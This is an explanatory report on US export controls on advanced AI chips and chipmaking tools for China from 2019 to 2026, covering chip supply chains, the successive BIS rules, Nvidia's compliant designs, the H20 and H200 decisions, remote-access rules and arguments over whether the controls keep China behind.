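# US chip export controls and China's chip industry: what the record shows about denying compute

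## What AI compute is made of and where its supply can be cut

Since 2019 the United States has used export controls to keep China from getting the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The early rules covered particular companies and some manufacturing equipment. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, extended them to advanced AI chips in general, and it has revised them repeatedly since. Chinese firms have responded by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries and building their own. Some observers think the controls have kept China far behind, while others think they have let a lot through and sped up the growth of a Chinese chip industry.

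The export controls target compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Specialised processors, called AI chips or accelerators, supply most of it, and they are expensive. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives a release price of $34,000 for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Denying compute looks feasible because a frontier developer, meaning one that builds the most capable models, needs tens of thousands of these chips, and only a handful of firms can make the parts.

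### The parts of an AI chip

Training and running a model both consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work better than ordinary processors because they carry out many operations in parallel. A piece of silicon called the logic die does the arithmetic. Current equipment cannot make a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more arithmetic in one package put several dies side by side, as Nvidia does with two in its Blackwell generation.

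High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic dies, which do the calculations, and consists of ordinary memory dies stacked on top of one another. It holds the numbers that make up the model and has to deliver them fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. This has become harder. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Spending has shifted accordingly. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of what the four big American designers spent on chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while logic dies stayed at about 13 to 14 percent.

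Thousands of tiny wires have to run between the logic and the memory, more than a circuit board can carry, so manufacturers mount both on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and the leading version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

Since a chip needs all of these parts, the scarcest one limits output. A Blackwell GPU needs eight stacks of HBM, so a company with enough good logic dies for a million GPUs but only four million stacks can finish just half a million. The scarcest part changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging limited world production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory has limited it since. A government can cut the supply by denying a single part, as long as the target cannot make or replace it.

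### The firms that make it

AI chips are produced by a chain of specialized companies. Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories to make them, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC is the foundry for nearly all the world's AI chips. Three firms supply the memory, and both they and TSMC buy their most complex machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

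| Step | Leading firms | Main Chinese counterparts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Nvidia; also Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei |
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | None yet |

Most of these firms are based outside the United States. Nvidia and Micron are American, but TSMC is Taiwanese, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and ASML is Dutch. To restrict their sales, the US government must either get other governments to cooperate or apply its own law to foreign companies.

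*How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes how a foundry processes a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, wash away part of the coating and etch the material underneath. They repeat this layer by layer, in hundreds of steps, before a saw cuts the wafer into dies.

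A process node is a generation of this manufacturing technology. Names such as "7nm" and "3nm" once referred to a length on the chip but now indicate how densely a process packs transistors, the switches that do the computing. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its newest generation, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. SMIC's best mass-production process, a 7nm-class node called N+3, fits 113 million, so a Chinese die of the same size holds about half as many.

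The printing step, lithography, accounts for much of that gap. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns. ASML's *Light and lasers* says the most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and can print features of 38 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. To produce it, ASML fires a laser twice at a falling droplet of tin, first to flatten it and then to vaporise it, and repeats this 50,000 times a second. Only ASML sells EUV machines. A chipmaker without one can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with DUV (multipatterning), but this adds steps and causes more defects.

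Defects determine yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random with density *D* per unit of area, a die of area *A* has none with probability e^(−*DA*), so yield drops exponentially as dies grow. In an example from Epoch AI, a production line where 70 percent of phone-sized dies (137 square millimetres) work would yield only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre AI dies. Huawei shrank the two logic dies in its main AI chip from about 665 square millimetres each in 2025 to about 400 in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. At the defect density in the example, that change would raise yield from about 18 to 35 percent.

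### Why it takes tens of thousands of chips

An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If training a model takes 10²⁶ operations, one H100 at full speed would need about 1,600 years. Fifty thousand of them, each running at 40 percent of that speed, would need about a month.

Real projects have grown in line with this pattern. Grunewald and Phenicie cite estimates of 10,000 Nvidia chips for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and 25,000 newer ones for GPT-4 in 2023. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives a figure of about 1.3 million chips by January 2026 for two Amazon campuses that serve the developer Anthropic. Those are Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, each with about two thirds of the H100's arithmetic speed.

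The chips also have to work as one machine. During training, each chip does part of the calculation, keeps exchanging results with the others, and sits idle while it waits for data. Nvidia links 72 Blackwell GPUs in a rack, where each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. Each chip can send only 100 gigabytes a second outside the rack, so programmers try to keep the heaviest exchanges inside it. Running a finished model takes less arithmetic per answer, but it can still require many chips, because a large model can be spread across the memory of many chips and a popular service has to answer many users at once.

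Much of the leverage of export controls comes from the number of chips that frontier training requires. A smuggled shipment of a few hundred chips can equip a university laboratory, but a frontier training run would take a hundred or more such shipments, plus the network to connect the chips.

### Counting compute in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of shipments, calculates it by multiplying the number of chips by the ratio of each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second to the H100's. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because it understands that the major laboratories now use it widely for both training and running models.

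The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to stay within the American limits of the time, rates at about 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on China and technology, counts about 1.5 million H20s that Chinese customers bought legally and converts them to 224,000 H100e. The B200, from the Blackwell generation, rates at about 2.5 H100e, or about 17 times as much as the H20. The B200's exact rating depends on the system around it; You et al. note that Nvidia rates the chip about 10 percent higher in its GB200 systems than on its own.

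That ratio is badly misleading for some work. A language model writes its answer one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and the chip has to reread the model's numbers from memory for each token, so memory bandwidth limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but gave it unusually high bandwidth, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at running models. The H20's low rating is more accurate for training, where arithmetic matters more.

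The unit also leaves out software. Epoch AI cites measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the same rack of Nvidia chips produced 1,920 tokens per second per GPU under one program for running models and 9,228 under another. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably deliver less in practice than their H100e figures suggest. Adding up China's compute in H100e can therefore understate the contribution of H20s that run models and overstate that of Huawei's chips.

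In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index for running models to try to improve on the H100e. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. ChinaTalk acknowledges the H100e's faults but uses it for lack of a better measure.

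### Four places to cut the supply

A government can try to keep a rival from getting finished chips, their components, or the tools that make those components, or from using chips remotely.

A ban on finished chips takes effect at once because the seller stops shipping. How much it denies depends on where the regulator sets the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated a 23.6-fold performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips under American rules, and found that a change in policy would shrink it to 3.54-fold. Permitted buyers can also pass the chips on to forbidden ones, which is known as diversion. Accelerators are small for their price, and officials have to track them through every resale.

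Cutting off components hurts China's own chip industry. Huawei can design an accelerator without American permission, but it needs manufacturers for the logic dies and memory. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. A rule that covered only finished chips would not have restricted these parts. Buyers who expect a component ban can stockpile beforehand, which weakens the ban at least for a while.

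Chipmaking tools are the part of the supply chain furthest from the data centre. Denying them takes the longest to show results, because a factory can keep running the machines it already owns, but it can limit the number and quality of a rival's chips for years. It also needs the most partners. Epoch AI's survey of die-stacking equipment found that export controls cover the machines that Lam Research, an American firm, sells for etching vertical connections through silicon, but not those of its Japanese competitor, Tokyo Electron. With such a gap, the American firm may lose the sale while the Chinese factory buys its machine from the competitor.

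Remote access is the hardest of these to detect. A Chinese developer can rent restricted chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the network, so no chip crosses the Chinese border. To stop this, the government has to control a service, and it first has to learn who the customers are. ChinaTalk describes the existing controls on such use as "weak-to-nonexistent". It asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

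### Relative and absolute denial

Whether these measures succeed depends on their goal. Relative denial keeps a rival well behind the leader in compute, while absolute denial keeps the rival below a fixed amount, whatever the leader has. A government in a commercial or military race may be satisfied with relative denial, but one that fears anyone building a model with a certain capability needs absolute denial.

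When AI compute is growing quickly, controls can keep a rival far behind the leader without stopping the rival's own purchases from growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose the leader's purchases grow at that rate and controls hold the rival's purchases to a tenth of them. Relative denial then succeeds every year, but the rival's purchases also grow 2.5-fold a year, and after about two and a half years it is buying as much as the leader buys today. To freeze the rival's purchases at their present level, controls would have to hold them to 4 percent of the leader's after one year and 1.6 percent after two.

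A fixed amount of compute also becomes easier to get as chips improve. The H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's 2016 flagship. A smuggler who once needed five H100s can now supply the same compute with two B200s.

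## What the United States restricted, and when

A company needs a licence from BIS to send a controlled item to a controlled country or customer, and the review policy for that item mostly determines whether it gets one. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses nearly every application, while under "case-by-case" review it may approve some. A change in review policy can therefore make a practically forbidden sale possible while the chip stays on the controlled list, as happened with Nvidia's H200 in January 2026.

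### Huawei and SMIC

In May 2019 the Commerce Department accused Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran and put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which nobody may send American goods or technology without a licence. The listing hit Huawei's American suppliers but hardly affected TSMC, which made Huawei's best chips in Taiwan. In May and August 2020 the department therefore rewrote its foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or machines. Every advanced foundry uses American machines, so TSMC had to comply, and it stopped shipping to Huawei that September. Most of the later chip controls use the same legal mechanism.

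SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018. American officials lobbied the Dutch government, which let the export licence lapse in 2019, so the machine never left the Netherlands. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but applied a presumption of denial only to equipment needed uniquely for nodes of 10nm and below. Most chipmaking machines can be used for several nodes, so SMIC could keep buying a good deal of American equipment.

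### October 2022: a whole country

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved from listing companies to restricting China as a whole. In the preamble to the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS cites China's use of advanced computing for nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and surveillance. BIS also argues that China deliberately mixes civilian and military industry, making it hard for an exporter to tell how an item will be used.

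A chip needed a licence for export to China if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and score at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications and used the foreign direct product rule to stop foundries such as TSMC from making chips above the limits for Chinese customers.

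The same rule restricted chipmaking tools. American firms needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that made logic chips at 16nm or 14nm and below, ordinary memory (DRAM) at 18nm and below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such a factory, even with equipment that contained nothing American. The tool controls took effect on the day of the announcement, the limits on people took effect five days later, and the chip controls followed on 21 October. When companies complained about the haste, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

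BIS did not have the same control over ASML or the Japanese toolmakers, which could keep selling machines that their American competitors could not. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July, and the Netherlands began requiring them on 1 September for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image by placing water between the lens and the wafer. The Dutch rule covered the NXT:2000i and later models but not the older 1970i and 1980i, which can also print 7nm-class chips with multipatterning. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over shipments of those two models to advanced factories, and the Dutch government took over the licensing in September 2024. Chinese chipmakers therefore had most of a year to buy the newer machines and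 longer to buy the older ones.

### How Nvidia designed around two formulas

Nvidia's A100, its main AI chip of 2020 to 2022, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992. The H100 scores 15,832. Both chips also exceeded the limit on data exchange, so Nvidia could no longer sell them in China.

The 2022 rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by keeping its chips below one of the two thresholds. Getting the H100 under 4,800 would have meant giving up 70 percent of its arithmetic speed. Nvidia instead slowed the links between chips, from 600 gigabytes a second on the A100 to 400 on the A800, and from 900 on the H100 to 400 on the H800. Including the connection to the host processor, the total was roughly 460 for the A800 and 530 for the H800, both under the limit of 600. The arithmetic that AI developers use ran as fast as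 before. Chinese buyers lost some efficiency in large clusters, but each chip provided as many H100-equivalents as the version sold to American customers.

BIS closed this route a year later by dropping the condition on links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) keeps the arithmetic score, now under the name total processing performance (TPP), and adds performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. The rule has two tiers:

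- The upper tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and also those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 5.92. For China, BIS presumes denial.
- The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. An exporter has to notify BIS before shipping these to China, and BIS has 25 days to object.

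The rule includes a density test because a limit on TPP alone would be easy to evade. A designer could sell small, fast dies that each stay under 4,800, and the buyer could combine as many as needed.

| Chip | Links between chips (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Free | Controlled |
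| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

Nvidia built the H20 to fit the new formula. It disabled enough of the H100's die, which measures about 814 square millimetres, to cut TPP to 2,368, just over 1 percent below the lower tier's limit of 2,400. A chip with that TPP can still fall into the lower tier if its density reaches 3.2, but on a die this large the density is only 2.9. Since BIS no longer counted links, Nvidia could restore them to the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second. The formula had never included memory bandwidth either, so Nvidia could give the H20 the high bandwidth that makes it good at running models.

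The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to some forty other countries where BIS saw a risk of diversion, though BIS presumed approval for most of them. It presumed denial for any company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo (a group that includes China), wherever the company took delivery. A Chinese firm could therefore no longer have an H100 shipped to a subsidiary in Singapore. The government told Nvidia to comply at once, so the company had to stop selling the A800 and H800 in late October 2023, about three weeks before the rule generally took effect.

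### Memory, foundries and the AI Diffusion rule

Chinese companies could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung or SK Hynix until December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended these sales with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The new control covered memory stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included all HBM then in production. It applied to the Korean factories through the foreign direct product rule. The control covered stacks sold on their own, while memory already mounted in a finished accelerator, such as the H20, remained subject only to the limits for the accelerator. In the same package, BIS added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to the controls and 140 organisations to the Entity List.

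The next gap was that TSMC, though barred from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, could still make them for a customer that passed the dies on. BIS had anticipated this in 2023, when it told foundries to treat an order from a Chinese-headquartered company as suspicious if the chip would have more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. But that safeguard depended on the foundry knowing who the customer was and what the die was for. After TSMC dies turned up in a Huawei processor, BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule of 16 January 2025, which requires foundries to presume that any logic die made at 16nm or 14nm and below is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry can set the presumption aside if BIS has approved the designer, or if a trusted foundry or packaging company certifies that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has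 since extended the deadline for designers to apply for approval to 31 December 2026, and applicants may count as authorised for 180 days after applying.

In its last week in office, a day before the foundry rule, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Eighteen close allies would have had nearly free access, while most other countries would have faced a cap of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027 unless they struck a deal with Washington. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning the numbers that make up a trained model.

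The rule's controls on weights would also have limited the renting of computing power. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* explains that BIS treated some cloud services for Chinese AI developers as presumptive exports of controlled weights, so providers could not sell that computing time. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which industry and several allied governments had opposed. The National Law Review concludes that the withdrawal appeared to reopen the cloud loophole.

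The withdrawal also left a year of legal confusion, because BIS had announced it without removing the rule from the regulations. Lawyers were unsure which older requirements restated in the Diffusion rule still applied, including the 2023 license requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS settled this only on 31 May 2026, with guidance that the requirement had stayed in force throughout.

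### The H20 and the rare-earth truce

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. BIS can impose this requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, two features that the 2023 formula ignored. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

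The ban lasted three months. In July the administration promised licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade agreement over rare-earth magnets. The administration issued the licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales.

By then Beijing had begun to discourage its companies from buying Nvidia's chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials asked companies to justify their orders. In September the regulator told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Even with American licences, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

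China had also started using its own export controls. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in August 2023, and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, the day after BIS announced the HBM rule. Rare earths gave it much more leverage. These metals go into the magnets of electric motors, weapons and factory machines, and China refines around nine tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them, and car factories in several countries ran short within weeks. Washington restricted chip-design software in May and dropped the restriction in early July as part of the agreement that restarted Chinese rare earth shipments.

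A second round began at the end of September, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. It extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms, to stop those firms from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. This claim closely resembled the US foreign direct product rule. China also announced case-by-case review of exports used to make logic chips at 14nm and below, which would have given it some control over supplies to TSMC and its toolmakers.

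Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce on 30 October. China suspended the October measures for a year but kept the April licence requirements. In return, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). It had issued the rule six weeks earlier to fix a weakness in its enforcement. It left the chip thresholds unchanged, but China had shown that it could harm the United States in response to new controls.

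### The H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. Unlike the weakened H20, it has the H100's full arithmetic speed, and it has more memory than the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, put this into law. It replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Blackwell chips exceed both limits. The new TPP ceiling is more than four times the TPP of 4,800 at which the upper tier of 2023 begins, and this time BIS also limited memory bandwidth.

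The conditions are long. An exporter has to certify that:

- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and foundries will not divert capacity from them;
- the buyer will screen its customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely;
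- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment in the United States.

The cap still allows large exports. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could ship half a million to China. Those would provide about as much compute as half a million H100s, more than twice the total from all the H20s that Chinese customers bought legally. Because the cap rises with American purchases, it can limit China's supply relative to America's but sets no fixed limit on the total.

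The laboratory test also lets the government collect its surcharge, even though the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing before they go on to China. A presidential order of 14 January put a 25 percent import tariff on such chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China. As a result, a company in Shanghai may get a licence for H200s at home, while its branch in Malaysia almost certainly cannot. Beijing again limited imports. In January 2026, Chinese customs told its agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and officials advised companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month, Beijing approved a first batch for several large firms.

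### Remote access, since 19 November 2026

Throughout these years, a Chinese company could rent chips it was not allowed to buy, because BIS interpreted the export rules as not covering computing capacity provided over a network. BIS reached this conclusion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley.

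A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that opening. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but attributes its text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

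The rule controls hardware according to its use and still does not treat renting as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. An owner also needs a licence to switch chips it already has to that use. Suppliers cannot avoid the requirement by building a few American chips into a foreign machine.

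Twelve million TPP corresponds to about 760 H100s. At 40 percent of full speed, they would need more than five years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is low enough to catch any serious attempt at frontier training. It applies to a single data centre or to several linked data centres that work as one. A developer that rents 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites may therefore stay under it. Those chips would be of little use for training one large model, but they could run finished models for many users.

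The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal are contestable, which is unsurprising given the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

The second part of the rule, on physical diversion, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without this licence, while a local competitor has to apply. The rule also gives foundries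 and packaging companies fewer ways to clear orders from designers they cannot vouch for, and it removes most of the AI Diffusion rule.

The table counts from October 2022 to the rule that addressed each gap.

| Gap left by the October 2022 rule | Rule that addressed it | Time open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips with full arithmetic speed and slower links (A800, H800) | October 2023 chip rule | About 12 months |
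| HBM sold separately | December 2024 memory rule | About 26 months |
| Foundry orders through intermediaries | January 2025 foundry due diligence rule | About 27 months |
| Renting chips in other countries | November 2026 remote-access rule | About 49 months |

The longest delay was over cloud rentals, even though US officials knew about the problem. BIS asked cloud companies to comment on customer checks in October 2023, the Commerce Department proposed such checks in January 2024, and the AI Diffusion rule included a version a year later. None of these came into operation. Restricting the A800 and H800 was easier because Nvidia sold them openly and BIS only had to change a formula. Restricting HBM meant imposing costs on South Korean firms, and restricting rentals meant telling data-centre owners in friendly countries whom they could serve.

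The H20 is missing from the table because Nvidia designed it to comply with the 2023 formula, not the 2022 one. Chinese companies could buy it without a licence for about a year and a half.

### Bills in Congress

All the measures since 2022 are regulations or executive decisions, so a president can reverse them without Congress, as happened with the H20 restrictions and the AI Diffusion rule. Three pending bills would fill remaining gaps or make parts of the policy harder to undo.

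The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to control access to restricted chips over a network. BIS could then regulate remote rentals of the chips directly instead of through controls on hardware shipments. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it.

The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. It would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location and require sellers to report signs of diversion to BIS. Nvidia opposes building tracking or shut-off functions into its chips, and Beijing's July 2025 complaint against the H20 concerned such functions.

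The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, including controls on the sale and maintenance of the immersion DUV machines that Chinese factories still buy. If the allies declined, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies through the foreign direct product rule, much as it did to TSMC in 2020.

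## The case that the controls have held China far behind

Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese developers have much less compute than their American rivals, and that Chinese factories cannot make up the difference without better machines. Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, is the fullest statement of this view. It concludes that the controls are causing Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia. An Asia Society essay published in early 2026 described the policy as a technology siege that is "working as intended". David Feith, in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), told a Senate committee in June that the controls were "biting". *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used similar reasoning to oppose H200 sales.

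McGuire helped develop export controls at the White House and the State Department, and Feith was responsible for technology at the National Security Council, so both have a stake in how the controls are judged. But their argument rests largely on published numbers, and later evidence could disprove each step.

### Machines are easier to deny than chips

McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a House subcommittee that chipmaking tools are the best place to apply pressure, because five companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan supply most of the market. The machines are also hard to smuggle. An EUV scanner is as big as a bus and takes three Boeing 747s to ship, whereas accelerators fit in ordinary luggage. A smuggled GPU works without Nvidia's help, but a smuggled scanner would probably not run for long, because a factory needs the manufacturer's engineers and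 spare parts for years after delivery.

Copying ASML's machines is slow because it also requires matching the parts its suppliers make. ASML gets its lenses and mirrors from a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and has told investors that it would effectively be unable to do business without that supply.

Some critics of the chip bans accept this part of the case. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that American policy is hastening China's rise, but it considers allied controls on tools far more effective than blanket bans on chips (ITIF, 2025).

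A Chinese factory that made advanced chips in quantity with Chinese machines would refute this step. McGuire estimates that a factory with only domestic equipment could now make chips of a kind first sold in 2004. One working Chinese EUV machine would be weaker evidence, since a chipmaker needs many of them running reliably every day.

### Few chips, and weaker ones

McGuire argues that SMIC cannot get past 7nm at scale without EUV machines. Nvidia last used that node for the A100. Huawei's current accelerators are already among the most powerful ever made at 7nm, so they have little room to improve. In late 2025, the best American chip was about five times as powerful. Huawei is trying to compensate by making more chips, but a shortage of good dies and memory limits how many it can make.

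McGuire also points to Huawei's roadmap, in which the 2026 chips have a lower TPP than the 2025 Ascend 910C. He suggests that TSMC, not SMIC, may have made most or even all of the dies in the earlier chips. That would explain why Huawei planned more modest chips once it depended on Chinese factories, and it fits Epoch AI's view that Huawei shrank its dies to raise yield. But a designer may also give up peak arithmetic speed for other qualities, so the roadmap alone does not prove that SMIC is struggling.

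Supporters disagree about how far SMIC has got. The Asia Society essay says it has a 5nm-class process, though an expensive one with yields far below TSMC's. China could still be far behind with such a process, because poor yields keep output small. The argument would fail if SMIC made large 5nm-class dies at yields close to TSMC's, or if Huawei shipped large numbers of chips as good as the H200 well before the end of 2027, the date on its roadmap for the first such chip.

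### The leader keeps moving

Nvidia's output is growing faster than China's. McGuire assumes that Huawei made twice as many accelerators in 2025 as the highest public estimate and that it will make five times as many again in 2027. Even then, the computing power of Huawei's yearly output would fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia would also make more chips and improve them much faster.

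This claim is about how far China trails the United States, so it depends on American growth as much as on Chinese weakness. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes export controls as half of a strategy whose other half is to expand American and allied capacity.

McGuire's widening gap is a forecast, and the gap between individual chips had been narrowing. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the best Chinese chip went from about a tenth of the speed of the best Western one in 2018 to about a third in 2025. TSMC made many of the Huawei chips in that comparison, so some of the progress took place in Taiwanese factories, which weakens the finding as evidence against McGuire. Blablová and Rahman still expect manufacturing limits to keep China at a disadvantage for the rest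 of the decade. McGuire's forecast would be wrong if Chinese production held steady or rose relative to Nvidia's for several years.

The gap could also have come from spending, since American companies spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones. McGuire attributes most of that difference to the shortage of chips that Chinese companies can buy, and notes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese buyers had kept that share, they would have far more compute than Huawei can supply, so the controls probably account for a large part of the gap. They may not account for all of it, because Chinese companies might not have matched the American spending boom even with free access to chips.

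### Whether American sales would replace Chinese chips

Opponents of the controls hope that selling Nvidia chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei. IFP replies that Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, so imported chips would add to China's total and displace hardly any domestic ones. Beijing can also reserve part of the market for Huawei through procurement rules. IFP estimates that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get at least 21 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China, and that with unlimited H200 sales, the ratio would fall below seven. Evidence that Huawei and SMIC cut production when Nvidia chips became available would weaken this argument.

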